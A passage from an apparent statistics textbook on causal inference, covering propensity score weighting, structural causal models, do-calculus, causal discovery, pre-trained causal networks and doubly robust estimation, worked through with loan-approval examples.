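Among the 320 loan applicants without clean records, the ATE weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 120 × 25 + 200 × 4 = 3,800, so the ESS is 1,000²/3,800 ≈ 263. For the 680 with clean records, it is 645. Multiplying all the weights by a constant leaves the ESS unchanged because only their relative sizes matter. Mackay and colleagues caution that the formula is an approximation because it ignores the sampling variability of the weights.

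Weighting can greatly reduce the effective sample size (ESS). Ridgeway uses data on 326 defendants in Florida murder cases from 1976 and 1977. Death sentences went to 10.2% of Black defendants and 11.9% of white defendants. Black defendants mostly had Black victims, and courts imposed death sentences more often when the victim was white. To estimate the ATT, the analyst takes being Black as the treatment and the victim's race as the covariate, then weights the white defendants by their odds of treatment. This lowers their death sentence rate to 4.8% and reverses the gap, to 5.5 percentage points against Black defendants. But only 9 of the 160 white defendants had Black victims, and these 9 carry 62% of the group's weight. The white group's ESS is 23, too small for much confidence in the estimate. The data also omit other facts about the crimes that could have influenced the sentences.

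Analysts should calculate the ESS within each treatment group. *Sensitivity of weighted least squares estimators to omitted variables* (2025) points out that the ESS for the whole sample may not equal the sum of the two groups' ESS, because their weights may be on different scales. A larger sum also doesn't guarantee a more precise estimate. In the loan data, overlap weights give an ESS of 555 for those with clean records and 303 for those without, a total of 858, compared with 908 for the ATE weights. The overlap estimate is still slightly more precise if outcomes are equally variable everywhere, because it gains precision in the smaller group, where effective observations are scarcer.

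A histogram of the scores in each treatment group shows where comparable people are missing. In the earlier example of a lender with five income bands, everyone in bands 4 and 5 has a clean record, so their score is 1, and the histogram has a tall bar at 1 with no applicants from the other group. The other diagnostics also reveal the problem. The weights of the applicants without clean records add up to 6,000 instead of 10,000, and their weighted average income band is 2 instead of 3. Weighting makes the problem much harder to overlook than it was with the straight-line regression, but does not solve it. The Hájek estimate is 0.37, compared with a true effect of 0.33.

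### Balance and predictive accuracy

A propensity score model is meant to balance the confounders between treated and untreated people, and this balance can get worse as the model predicts treatment more accurately. If the model predicted treatment perfectly, every score would be 0 or 1, and no treated person would have an untreated counterpart, so weighting could not make the two groups comparable.

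Suppose half of each job group in the loan data has its records at a lenient credit bureau and half at a strict one, and the bureau is connected to the lender's decision only through the applicant's record. Among applicants with steady jobs, 95% have clean records at the lenient bureau and 65% at the strict one. Among applicants without steady jobs, 80% have clean records at the lenient bureau and 20% at the strict one. Adding the bureau to the score model raises the share of applicants whose record it predicts correctly from 68% to 80%. But the effective sample size (ESS) falls from 263 to 123 among applicants without clean records, and from 645 to 493 among those with them. Adding the bureau does not reduce bias, because the bureau is an instrument, and it can even amplify the bias from any remaining confounding.

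The analyst should choose covariates for their role in the causal graph, then judge the propensity model by the balance it produces. If age remains unbalanced, adding age squared or an interaction between age and job may help, even if neither noticeably improves the model's predictions. Analysts who use machine learning can likewise tune their models for balance.

An analyst who sets the weights before looking at the decisions can't choose a model because it gives the answer they want. This is an advantage when the question is whether somebody discriminated.

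### Remedies for extreme weights

An applicant without a clean record whose score is 0.99 gets a weight of 100. The decision for one such applicant can change the estimate substantially, and a small error in the score, such as 0.98 instead of 0.99, halves the weight. There are several remedies, but some of them change which effect is estimated.

Normalizing and stabilizing the weights leave the estimand alone. Stabilizing does nothing further for an estimate that is already normalized, because it multiplies every weight in a group by the same constant. (Ye and Zhao call the Hájek estimator itself "stabilized", which can cause confusion.)

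Capping, or truncation, replaces scores below 0.1 with 0.1 and scores above 0.9 with 0.9. It keeps everyone in the sample and still targets the ATE, but introduces some bias while lowering the variance. In the school meals data, capping at these values changes the Horvitz–Thompson estimate from −1.52 to −0.71 and the Hájek estimate from −0.16 to −0.05. The large change in the Horvitz–Thompson estimate shows that a few extreme scores strongly influenced it.

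Covariate-balancing weights also keep the estimand. Instead of fitting the score model to predict treatment, the analyst picks its coefficients so that the weighted covariate means match those of the full sample exactly. For the treated group, the condition is

Σ AᵢXᵢ/e(Xᵢ) = Σ Xᵢ

where X includes a constant, so that the weights also add up to n. A similar condition applies to the untreated group. These weights balance only the quantities in the equations, so an analyst who wants equal variances has to include squares. They also can't create overlap. In the example with five income bands, the average band is 3, and nobody without a clean record is above band 3. The weights could match the average only by ignoring everyone in bands 1 and 2.

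Trimming drops people with extreme scores, such as those outside the range 0.1 to 0.9, which changes the estimand to the effect among those who remain. For the lender with five income bands, it removes bands 4 and 5 and changes the estimand from 0.33 to 0.27. The remaining population is easy to describe here, but with twenty covariates, "people with scores between 0.1 and 0.9" may mean little to a court or a regulator. Wang, Liu and Yang (2025) point out in *Rate doubly robust estimation for weighted average treatment effects* that if analysts choose the cutoffs from the data, different studies end up with different populations and their results are no longer comparable.

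Overlap weights also change the estimand, but they do so gradually, with people counting less as their scores approach 0 or 1. No weight exceeds 1. If the scores come from a logistic regression, overlap weights exactly balance the mean of every covariate in that regression.

The choice can matter a good deal. In *Variance Estimation for Weighted Average Treatment Effects*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared 234 Americans who ate a lot of fish with 873 who ate little or none. They combined weights with an outcome model to estimate the effect on blood mercury, measured on a scale where each unit is a doubling.

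| Population | Effective sample size | Estimate | Bootstrap standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 403 | 1.74 | 0.128 |
| The treated | 508 | 2.12 | 0.122 |
| Overlap population | 590 | 1.98 | 0.105 |

Overlap weights give the smallest standard error and bring every covariate's SMD below 0.1, which the ATE weights narrowly failed to do. But their estimate of 1.98 describes the effect in a different population, so it is not a more precise estimate of the ATE. An analyst whose question concerns all applicants, or all defendants, should keep the ATE if the data can support it. If the data can't, the analyst should state which population the new estimate describes.

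### Standard errors and small samples

If the analyst knew the true scores, the large-sample variance of the normalized ATE estimate would be

(1/n) × E[ {Y(1) − μ₁}² / e(X) + {Y(0) − μ₀}² / {1 − e(X)} ]

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the means of Y(1) and Y(0). For the loan data this gives a standard error of 0.036. The analyst actually estimated the scores from the same 1,000 applicants, which lowers the standard error to 0.033, because estimated scores also correct for chance imbalances. Software that treats the weights as fixed therefore reports intervals that are slightly too wide.

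Confidence intervals that treat the estimated weights as fixed are reliably conservative only for the ATE in large samples, although many analysts accept them as harmlessly cautious. *On the Conservativeness of Robust Variance Estimators* (2026) tests these intervals in models of survival times. In one of its two scenarios, 95% intervals contained the true value only 90.5% of the time with ATT weights and 91.9% with overlap weights. Intervals from a corrected formula that allowed for the estimation of the scores came close to 95%.

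Small samples cause more problems. Zhang, O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Variance and Confidence Interval Estimation in Small-Sample Propensity Score Analyses*, simulated 160 scenarios with 100 to 1,000 people, of whom 10% to 50% were treated. They drew 10,000 samples in each scenario and compared bootstrap confidence intervals with those from the sandwich estimator, a standard large-sample variance formula.

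The sandwich variance estimator that allows for estimated scores is correct in theory but performed worst in small samples. When only 10% of people had the treatment, its 95% intervals for the ATE often had coverage below 85%, even with 1,000 people. Methods that treated the scores as fixed also gave intervals that were too narrow in small samples, and too wide in larger ones. The bootstrap that refits the score model in every resample was the most reliable. Its intervals were somewhat too wide in small samples, and their coverage approached 95% in larger ones.

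Zhang and colleagues recommend the percentile interval, especially when one treatment group is much smaller than the other. This interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the bootstrap estimates. They also suggest resampling treated and untreated people separately. Otherwise, some resamples may contain so few treated people that the covariates predict treatment perfectly for part of the sample, and the logistic regression fails. With overlap weights, all the methods became reliable at much smaller sample sizes.

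Li and colleagues tested a shortcut that estimates the propensity scores once and resamples people with their scores attached. In samples of 1,000, using estimators that also included an outcome model, the shortcut worked well for the ATE but generally failed for the ATT and the overlap population when the effect varied between people. With only 50 people, 80% of them treated, the sandwich formula produced no answer in 16% to 31% of simulated samples, depending on the estimand. Only the ordinary bootstrap, which refits the models in each resample, performed acceptably in these small samples.

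The bootstrap also has limits. Zhang and colleagues left out the smallest and most uneven designs, such as 100 people with 10 treated, because the score model failed too often for any test to be possible. A lender with 100 applicants, 10 of them with blemished records, has the same problem, and changing the interval cannot make up for the missing comparisons.

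## Structural causal models

A structural causal model has an equation for who has a clean record, which outcome regression lacks, and one for how the lender decides, which propensity score weighting lacks. The analyst can use the model to work out which effects can be identified from the data, including some that covariate adjustment can't identify, and to ask what would have happened to a particular applicant with a different record.

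### The four parts of the model

Bellot and Dhir (2026), in *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification*, define a structural causal model (SCM) by four parts:

1. a set of variables V that the model explains
2. a set of unobserved inputs, written ε here
3. a function for each variable in V, which calculates its value from other variables in V and from the inputs
4. a probability distribution for the inputs

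The variables in V that a function takes as inputs are the direct causes, or parents, of the variable it calculates. The causal graph has an arrow from each parent to that variable.

One SCM for the loan example has three independent inputs, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1:

X = 1 if ε_X < 0.6

T = 1 if ε_T < 0.5 + 0.3X

Y = 1 if ε_Y < 0.2 + 0.4T + 0.5X − 0.3TX

Each variable is 0 otherwise. Simulating an applicant means drawing the three inputs and computing each variable in the order listed. If the inputs are 0.35, 0.90 and 0.75, the applicant has a steady job, because 0.35 is below 0.6, but her record is not clean, because 0.90 is above 0.8. The threshold for approval is then 0.7, and 0.75 is above it, so the lender refuses her. Many simulated applicants would reproduce the proportions in the original table.

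### Intervention and the truncated factorization

The analyst intervenes by replacing the equation for T with a fixed value. With T = 1, the simulated applicant's threshold rises to 0.8 and the lender approves her. Across all applicants, the approval rates are again 0.72 with T = 1 and 0.50 with T = 0.

That calculation used the equations, which an analyst with real data doesn't have. The truncated factorization gets the same answer from observable probabilities. If the graph has no loops and the inputs are independent, the joint distribution is a product with one factor per variable:

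P(v₁, …, v_k) = Πᵢ P(vᵢ | paᵢ)

where paᵢ stands for the values of the parents of Vᵢ. The parents depend only on other inputs, so εᵢ is independent of them, and P(vᵢ | paᵢ) is simply the probability that the function for Vᵢ returns vᵢ when its parents have those values.

Setting A to a replaces one function. The other functions and the distribution of their inputs stay the same, so their factors do too. The factor for A becomes 1 for the value a and 0 for any other value. For every combination of values in which A = a, this leaves

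P(v₁, …, v_k | do(A = a)) = Π P(vᵢ | paᵢ), taken over every variable except A

In the loan example, the full product is P(x) × P(t | x) × P(y | t, x), and the intervention removes the middle factor. Summing what remains over x gives

P(Y = 1 | do(T = t)) = Σₓ P(Y = 1 | T = t, X = x) × P(X = x)

This is the g-formula. Removing P(t | x) from the product is the same as dividing by it, as inverse probability weighting does.

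For this graph, the SCM identifies the effect but does not provide a new way to estimate it. The analyst still has to estimate the formula from a sample by regression, weighting or fitting the model's equations.

### Front-door adjustment

The SCM adds more when a confounder is missing from the files. Suppose a lender's applicants can take a free course on managing credit. Let T = 1 if an applicant took the course, M = 1 if her credit score is in the high band, and Y = 1 if the lender approves her. Diligence, U, affects both who takes the course and whom the lender approves, but the files don't record it. The graph has the arrows U → T, U → Y, T → M and M → Y, with these probabilities:

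P(U = 1) = 0.5

P(T = 1 | U) = 0.8 if U = 1 and 0.2 if U = 0

P(M = 1 | T) = 0.9 if T = 1 and 0.1 if T = 0

P(Y = 1 | M, U) = 0.2 + 0.4M + 0.3U

A file of 1,000 applicants would look like this:

| Applicants | Number | Approvals | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course, high band | 450 | 378 | 0.84 |
| Course, low band | 50 | 22 | 0.44 |
| No course, high band | 50 | 33 | 0.66 |
| No course, low band | 450 | 117 | 0.26 |

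The approval rate is 0.80 with the course and 0.30 without it, a raw gap of 0.50. The true effect is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, because the course raises the chance of a high band by 0.8 and a high band raises the chance of approval by 0.4.

Covariate adjustment cannot recover this number, because the back-door path runs through diligence, which is unrecorded, and the only other column, the score band, is a mediator. Adjusting for the score band gives a gap of 0.18 in both bands, all of it due to diligence.

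The front-door formula uses the mediator differently:

P(y | do(t)) = Σ_m P(m | t) × Σ_t′ P(y | m, t′) × P(t′)

The inner sum gives the approval rate if the lender's applicants all had score band m. Half the applicants took the course, so it is 0.5 × 0.84 + 0.5 × 0.66 = 0.75 for the high band and 0.5 × 0.44 + 0.5 × 0.26 = 0.35 for the low band. The outer sum weights these by how often each band follows from the course:

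P(Y = 1 | do(T = 1)) = 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.71

P(Y = 1 | do(T = 0)) = 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.35 = 0.39

The difference is 0.32, the true effect, and the calculation never used U.

Besides overlap, the formula requires that the whole effect of T on Y passes through M, that no open back-door path connects T and M, and that T blocks every back-door path between M and Y. Each of these conditions can easily fail. If the lender also likes to see a course certificate, which adds 0.05 to the chance of approval, the true effect is 0.37 but the formula still gives 0.32. If diligence raises the chance of a high band by 0.2 and the course raises it by only 0.6, the true effect is 0.24 but the formula gives 0.35. The second failure seems likely in practice, since diligent people tend to pay on time whether or not they take a course. Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026) note in *Causal Foundation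 Models* that researchers use the front-door approach much less than adjustment for covariates.

### Do-calculus

The front-door formula is one result of Pearl's do-calculus (1995), a general method with three rules for rewriting an expression that contains do(·). If repeated use of the rules removes every do(·), the analyst can estimate the resulting formula from the data. In the rules below, A, B and W are sets of variables, of which A and W may be empty, and "separated" means that A and W together block every path between B and Y.

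1. Drop an observation: P(y | do(a), b, w) = P(y | do(a), w) if B and Y are separated in the graph without the arrows into A.
2. Exchange an intervention for an observation: P(y | do(a), do(b), w) = P(y | do(a), b, w) if B and Y are separated in the graph without the arrows into A and out of B.
3. Drop an intervention: P(y | do(a), do(b), w) = P(y | do(a), w) if B and Y are separated in the graph without the arrows into A and into B. (After removing the arrows into A, keep those into any member of B that still affects a variable in W.)

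For the credit course, the derivation takes four lines:

P(y | do(t)) = Σ_m P(m | do(t)) × P(y | do(t), m)

= Σ_m P(m | t) × P(y | do(t), do(m))

= Σ_m P(m | t) × P(y | do(m))

= Σ_m P(m | t) × Σ_t′ P(y | m, t′) × P(t′)

The first line splits the approval rate by score band. The second applies rule 2 twice, because nothing confounds the course and the band, and nothing confounds the band and the decision once the analyst has set the course. The third applies rule 3, because the course has no remaining path to the decision once the band is fixed. The last line is back-door adjustment for T, which also follows from the rules.

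Do-calculus is complete, meaning that if an effect is identifiable from the graph, the rules will produce a formula for it. Stith and colleagues explain that two groups of researchers proved this in 2006. If an analyst shows that the rules cannot remove do(·), then no adjustment can identify the effect from the graph alone. Assuming a form for the equations, such as linearity, can sometimes still identify it.

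Suppose the lender loses the score column. The graph then has only T → Y and the hidden common cause U, and the effect is not identifiable. The data still limit it. Bellot and Dhir give the standard bounds:

P(T = t, Y = 1) ≤ P(Y(t) = 1) ≤ P(T = t, Y = 1) + P(T ≠ t)

We get the lower bound by assuming that the lender would have refused everyone whose outcome under t is missing, and the upper bound by assuming that it would have approved them all. The approval rate would therefore be between 0.40 and 0.90 if everyone took the course, and between 0.15 and 0.65 if nobody did, so the effect is between −0.25 and 0.75. The score column and the front-door assumptions together narrow this range to a single value, 0.32.

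### Counterfactuals for one person

A refused applicant may want to know whether the lender would have approved *her* with a clean record. Her refusal is itself evidence about the unrecorded parts of her file, and an average effect ignores it. An SCM uses it in three steps:

1. Abduction: work out what the observed facts imply about the unobserved inputs.
2. Action: replace the equation for the treatment.
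3. Prediction: calculate the outcome with the updated inputs and the new equation.

In the loan SCM, an applicant with a steady job and a blemished record had an approval threshold of 0.7. The lender refused her, so her ε_Y is between 0.7 and 1. Setting T = 1 raises the threshold to 0.8. Her chance of approval is then the share of that range below 0.8, which is 0.1/0.3, or one third. Of the 36 applicants like her in the original data, 12 would have got the loan.

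That answer depends on how ε_Y enters the equation, and the graph does not specify this. Three SCMs with the same graph and the same thresholds give three different answers:

| How the unobserved input affects the decision | Average effect | Her chance of approval with a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| One input, which works the same way for clean and blemished records | 0.22 | 1/3 |
| Two independent inputs, one for clean records and one for blemished | 0.22 | 0.80 |
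| One input, reversed for clean records (1 − ε_Y in place of ε_Y) | 0.22 | 1 |

The second model would fit a lender that sends clean and blemished files to different loan officers whose judgments are unrelated. The third is odd, since whatever counts against an applicant with a blemished record would count in her favor if her record were clean. But all three models produce the same data, and they would also produce the same results in an experiment that assigned records at random, so such an experiment could not tell them apart.

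If we assume that a clean record never hurts an applicant's chances, we get one third. That assumption is plausible for credit records, but it is an extra assumption about individuals, and anyone estimating one person's counterfactual should state it. Without such an assumption, we can conclude from the data and the graph only that her chance is at least one third.

### Obtaining the graph

So far we have assumed that the graph is known. In practice, people who know the process draw most graphs, and the order of events rules out many arrows. For example, a loan decision can't affect a job the applicant held a year before. In *Use What You Know*, Reuter, Dhir and colleagues (2026) argue that people often know that one thing causes another without knowing whether the effect is direct. We know that smoking causes cancer, but whether the arrow between them should be direct depends on which biological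 steps the graph includes.

Causal discovery tries to learn the graph from data. The best-known method is the PC algorithm, which takes its name from the first names of Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour:

1. Join every pair of variables with a line.
2. Remove the line between two variables if they are independent, either on their own or given some set of their neighbors.
3. Find each trio A – C – B in which no line joins A and B. If C was not in the set that made A and B independent, C must be a collider, so draw A → C ← B.
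4. Direct any remaining line that has only one possible direction, because the other would create a loop or a new collider.

The PC algorithm assumes that no common cause is missing from the data. It also assumes faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only when the graph implies it, not because two effects cancel. Suppose a clean record directly raises the chance of approval by 0.10, but applicants with clean records ask for larger loans, which lowers it by 0.10. Record and decision then look independent, so PC removes the line between them. In step 3 it wrongly makes loan size a collider, with an arrow from the decision to loan size.

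Even when the assumptions hold, PC may not determine the size of an effect. In the original loan data, job, record and decision all depend on one another whatever the analyst conditions on, so PC removes no lines and directs none. Six graphs fit the data equally well. Depending on the graph, the effect of the record on the decision is 0.22 or 0.354, as before, or 0 if the decision affects the record. Knowing that the decision came last rules out 0 but leaves both other values possible.

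Graphs that imply the same independencies are equivalent, and they have the same lines and the same colliders of the kind found in step 3. Telling them apart takes outside knowledge or further assumptions. The LiNGAM algorithm assumes linear equations with noise that is not normally distributed, which can reveal the direction of an arrow. FCI, a relative of PC, allows for hidden common causes and usually leaves more arrows undetermined. In *Uncovering Bias Paths with LLM-guided Causal Discovery*, Zanna and Sano (2025) asked a language model about causes, choosing pairs of variables partly by how strongly they were associated. Their method matched or outperformed standard methods at recovering paths such as sex → education → income from noisy, partly simulated census data.

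A wrong graph can change the estimated effects. Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026) found this in *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, using records of 299 heart failure patients. They drew one graph with a medical expert and learned others with four algorithms. The expert's graph joined 27 pairs of variables. The PC and FCI graphs each included 7 of these pairs and 4 others, while the LiNGAM graph included 10 of them and 3 others. The researchers then estimated the effect of gender on death under the expert's graph and the FCI graph, using a template called the standard fairness model to sort the covariates into mediators and confounders.

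| Effect of gender on death | Expert's graph | FCI graph |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | −6.9 points | +3.2 points |
| Indirect, through mediators | −4.5 points | +5.0 points |

Both effects changed sign, but this is weak evidence about gender because neither direct effect is distinguishable from zero. With the expert's graph, the standard deviations exceeded 39 percentage points. The covariates' roles changed more clearly, with every covariate except ejection fraction, a measure of how well the heart pumps, going from mediator to confounder under the FCI graph. The expert's graph isn't a reliable benchmark either, since it relies on one person's judgment and the medical literature, and it contains loops, which these algorithms rule out.

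### Fitting the equations with neural networks

An analyst with a causal graph can estimate an effect by fitting every equation in the model. *Estimating Causal Bounds from Observational Data With Neural Generative Models* (2026) describes a version of this method that uses a separate neural network for each variable. Each network takes the values of the variable's parents and unobserved inputs, and returns a probability for each of the variable's possible values. After training the networks to reproduce the observed data, the analyst fixes the treatment and uses the remaining networks to calculate the outcome.

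A model can fit the data perfectly even when the effect is not identifiable. *Computational Identifiability* (2026) describes a check that searches the neural models that fit the data for the one with the largest effect and the one with the smallest. If the two effects agree up to sampling error, the effect is identified. For the credit course, both searches should end near 0.32 when the files include the score band. Without it, they should end near 0.75 and −0.25. The check does numerically what do-calculus does algebraically, so it also depends on the graph being correct.

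### Networks pre-trained on simulated models

Since 2025 researchers have also trained networks that estimate effects in new datasets without further fitting. Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025) trained one such network, *Do-PFN*, on millions of simulated SCMs. For each SCM, they generated a dataset, intervened on the treatment, and trained the network to predict the results of the intervention from the dataset alone. Given a table of treatments, covariates and outcomes, the trained network predicts the distribution of outcomes under each treatment value.

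Robertson and colleagues tested Do-PFN on six kinds of causal graph, with 100 simulated datasets for each. Some graphs needed back-door adjustment and some front-door adjustment, but the network was not given this information. It predicted effects about as well as software that fitted the equations using the true graph, and better than standard methods that, like Do-PFN, were not given the graph. When a hidden confounder made the effect unidentifiable, the network's predictions were suitably spread out. But the simulated test datasets resembled the ones it had trained on, so these results are little evidence of how well it would work on real lending data.

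Giving such a network part of the causal graph helps it predict effects. In an example from Reuter and colleagues, T causes Y through a linear equation with normal noise, and no amount of data can show the direction. The network gives equal weight to both directions by default, but predicts the correct effect when given the information that T causes Y. With such information, their general network performed as well as networks trained for one particular causal structure.

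Zhu, Mansoldo and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Foundation Model for Structure and Outcome Prediction*, trained a single network to predict both the graph and the outcomes. They tested it on 500 simulated datasets whose equations took a form absent from its training data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.89 at finding arrows, compared with 0.69 for PC and 0.53 for FCI. It also predicted individual counterfactuals. In data on law students, its mean squared error in predicting grades under a different treatment value fell from 0.90 to 0.12 when it was also given the student's actual grade. But the "true" counterfactuals came from software that had fitted equations to an assumed graph, so the low error shows agreement with those equations. The refused loan applicant's case shows how much the choice of equations can matter.

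Pre-training cannot make an unidentifiable effect identifiable, so Bellot and Dhir train a network to report the range of effects consistent with the data. They simulate data from a family of SCMs broad enough to represent any SCM with discrete variables. For one yes-or-no treatment and one yes-or-no outcome, a hidden variable with eight values is enough, one for each combination of two possible treatments and four ways the outcome could respond. In tests with 400 observations, the network's ranges always contained the correct values and had an average width of 0.63, the same as those from a conventional algorithm. The network took 25 milliseconds to compute them, compared with 1.5 seconds for the algorithm.

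Comparisons with ordinary regression and weighting have given mixed results. Stith and colleagues used two datasets built from the job training data that Słoczyński reanalyzed. They simulated the outcomes so that the true effects were known and ignorability held. The table gives the error in the estimated ATE as a share of the true ATE.

| Method | 16,177 people | 2,675 people |
|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN (pre-trained) | 0.17 | 0.24 |
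| Do-PFN (pre-trained) | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| CausalFM (pre-trained) | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Separate outcome regressions for each treatment group | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| Inverse probability weighting | 0.15 | 0.08 |

Do-PFN and CausalFM missed most of the effect. CausalPFN, whose training data all satisfied ignorability, came close to the conventional methods. It took 18 seconds, while the carefully tuned regressions took half an hour. Weighting still had the smaller error in both datasets.

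CausalPFN's intervals did worse than its estimates. Mourao, Hajage and colleagues (2026), in *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*, simulated two medical studies in which all the usual assumptions held. With 1,000 patients, its 95% intervals contained the true effect only 54% of the time in one study and 68% in the other. Outcome regression with a plain logistic model managed about 95% in both. In the first study, CausalPFN's coverage fell from 76% to 54% as the sample grew from 200 to 1,000, because the intervals narrowed around an average error that stayed at about 0.03, half the size of the true effect. (Stith and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether Mourao and colleagues had calibrated the network first, which might have improved its intervals.)

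An error that persists as the sample grows suggests bias. In *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*, Melnychuk, Balazadeh and colleagues (2026) identify a likely source. If most of the simulated SCMs in training have little confounding, the network learns a prior that favors little confounding, and new data may never fully correct it. The resulting error resembles the regularization bias of flexible outcome regressions. Melnychuk and colleagues add a correction based on the propensity score, and in their experiments the corrected intervals came to match those of a standard doubly robust estimator as the sample grew.

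## Combining regression and weighting

The doubly robust estimator that Melnychuk and colleagues used as a benchmark combines an outcome regression with propensity scores, and it is consistent if either model is correct. Statisticians also call it augmented inverse probability weighting, or AIPW. It has four steps:

1. Fit an outcome model and predict each person's outcome under both treatment values.
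2. Fit a propensity score model.
3. Calculate each person's residual, which is their actual outcome minus the prediction for the treatment they had.
4. Weight the residuals by inverse probability and use them to correct the regression estimate.

In symbols, the estimate is

(1/n) Σᵢ { μ̂₁(Xᵢ) − μ̂₀(Xᵢ) } + (1/n) Σᵢ { Aᵢ[Yᵢ − μ̂₁(Xᵢ)] / ê(Xᵢ) − (1 − Aᵢ)[Yᵢ − μ̂₀(Xᵢ)] / [1 − ê(Xᵢ)] }

The first sum is the outcome regression estimate, and the second is the correction. If the outcome model predicts too many approvals for applicants with clean records, their residuals are negative on average and lower the estimate. The weights make these applicants represent all applicants, including those whose decision with a clean record we never see.

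Suppose the outcome model for the loan data ignores jobs. It then predicts an approval rate of 0.741 for everyone with a clean record and 0.388 for everyone without one. Among applicants with clean records, the lender actually approved 0.80 of those with steady jobs and 0.60 of the rest. With the correct scores, the weighted residuals average

0.6 × (0.80 − 0.741) + 0.4 × (0.60 − 0.741) = −0.021

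which corrects 0.741 to 0.72. The same calculation for blemished records adds 0.112 and corrects 0.388 to 0.50.

| Outcome model | Propensity scores | Regression part | Correction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores jobs | Correct (0.8 and 0.5) | 0.354 | −0.134 | 0.22 |
| Correct | 0.68 for everyone | 0.22 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Ignores jobs | 0.68 for everyone | 0.354 | 0 | 0.354 |

In the second row, the outcome model gets all four approval rates right, so the residuals average zero in every cell and the wrong weights don't bias the estimate. In the third row, the residuals average zero within each record group, and equal weights keep those averages at zero, so the estimate is the raw gap.

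The correction may be small with real data. In the school meals study, Ye and Zhao got −0.017 from outcome regression and −0.019 from the doubly robust estimator, with standard errors of about 0.23. The two weighting estimates were −1.52 and −0.16, so combining the models removed most of weighting's instability.

### Why one correct model is enough

Let m₁(X) and g(X) be the functions that the fitted outcome model and score model approach in large samples, whether or not they are correct. The true functions are μ₁(X) = E[Y | A = 1, X] and e(X). The estimated mean of Y(1) then approaches

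E[ m₁(X) + A{Y − m₁(X)} / g(X) ]

= E[ m₁(X) + e(X){μ₁(X) − m₁(X)} / g(X) ]

= E[μ₁(X)] + E[ {e(X) − g(X)} × {μ₁(X) − m₁(X)} / g(X) ]

The second line averages within each covariate profile, where a share e(X) of people are treated and the treated people's mean outcome is μ₁(X). The third line adds and subtracts μ₁(X). Under the usual three assumptions, E[μ₁(X)] is E[Y(1)], so the last term is the bias. It is zero if g = e or if m₁ = μ₁. The proof for Y(0) is the same with the treatment groups swapped.

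### Errors that multiply

The bias term is a product of the two models' errors, which matters even when neither model is correct. In the earlier example of regularization bias, a penalty removed half of the difference between job groups from the outcome models. Suppose a similar penalty changes the propensity scores from 0.8 and 0.5 to 0.74 and 0.59. The table gives the bias for this case and for a stronger and a weaker penalty.

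| Share of the job difference missing from both models | Regression alone | Normalized weighting alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 13.4 points | 13.4 points | 13.4 points |
| Half | 6.7 points | 6.8 points | 3.6 points |
| One tenth | 1.3 points | 1.4 points | 0.16 points |

Halving both errors leaves roughly a quarter of the bias, and cutting both to a tenth leaves roughly a hundredth.

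This is why the doubly robust estimator works with machine learning. In the earlier example of a slow learner, 100 times as many applicants divided the learner's error by only about 4 and the standard error by 10. The product of two such errors falls by a factor of about 16, so the bias becomes negligible relative to the standard error as the sample grows. The usual requirement is that both models' errors shrink faster than n^(−1/4), but the outcome model's error can shrink more slowly if the propensity score model's error shrinks fast enough to compensate.

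Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, call this insensitivity to small errors Neyman orthogonality. Inverse probability weighting lacks it, and they advise against combining plain weighting with generic machine learning methods. They also warn that the n^(−1/4) rate is demanding. Random forests with default settings may not reach it, and no known method reaches it for an arbitrary function of many covariates. The function must have some simplifying structure, such as depending on only a few of the covariates.

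### Cross-fitting and double machine learning

Flexible learners cause another problem if the analyst fits and applies them on the same people. A model that memorizes every decision in its training data has residuals of zero, so the correction vanishes and the estimate is only as good as the regression. Cross-fitting prevents this by making predictions only for people the model has not seen. For the loan applicants, it could work as follows:

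1. Divide the 1,000 applicants at random into five groups of 200.
2. Set one group aside, and fit the outcome and score models to the other 800 applicants.
3. Use those models to calculate, for each of the 200, the predicted effect plus the weighted residual.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the other four groups.
5. Average the 1,000 values to get the estimate, and divide their standard deviation by √1,000 to get its standard error.

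Every applicant contributes to both fitting and estimation, so in large samples cross-fitting loses no precision. Small errors in the models hardly affect the estimate, so the standard error can be calculated from the applicants' values without a bootstrap. For example, when the models match the loan table exactly, a refused applicant with a steady job and a blemished record has a value of 0.10 − (0 − 0.70)/0.2 = 3.6, and an approved applicant of the same kind has a value of −1.4. The standard deviation of all 1,000 values is 1.045. Dividing it by √1,000 gives a standard error of 0.033, the same as for regression and weighting.

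Double machine learning (DML) combines cross-fitting with an orthogonal formula such as AIPW. Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues set out the general method in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Causal Parameters* (2016). A companion note, *Double/Debiased/Neyman Machine Learning of Treatment Effects* (2017), applies it to the ATE and the ATT, and *Double Machine Learning for Inequality Decompositions* (2025) uses it for gaps between groups.

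The estimate depends somewhat on the random split. Ahrens and colleagues estimated how much a hospital admission raised Americans' out-of-pocket medical spending. For one group of patients, five splits gave effects between $3,204 and $3,486, a range of about 30% of the standard error. They recommend repeating the procedure and reporting the median, with a standard error that accounts for variation between splits. The choice of models can matter much more. For the same patients at the next survey, random forests gave an effect of $937, while a linear outcome model and a logistic score model gave $2,534. Both estimates used a doubly robust formula and had standard errors of just over $400. An analyst should therefore try several learners and compare how well they predict for people outside their training data.

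### Targeted maximum likelihood

An analyst can also adjust the outcome predictions so that they need no correction at the end. The simplest way is to fit the interacted outcome regression by weighted least squares, using the inverse probability weights. The weighted residuals then sum to zero in each treatment group, so no correction is needed. Hartman, Hazlett and Sadeghpour (2026), in *Inference with weights*, note that the result is numerically an AIPW estimate. They also found that its robust standard errors were up to 30% smaller than those from a weighted regression on treatment alone.

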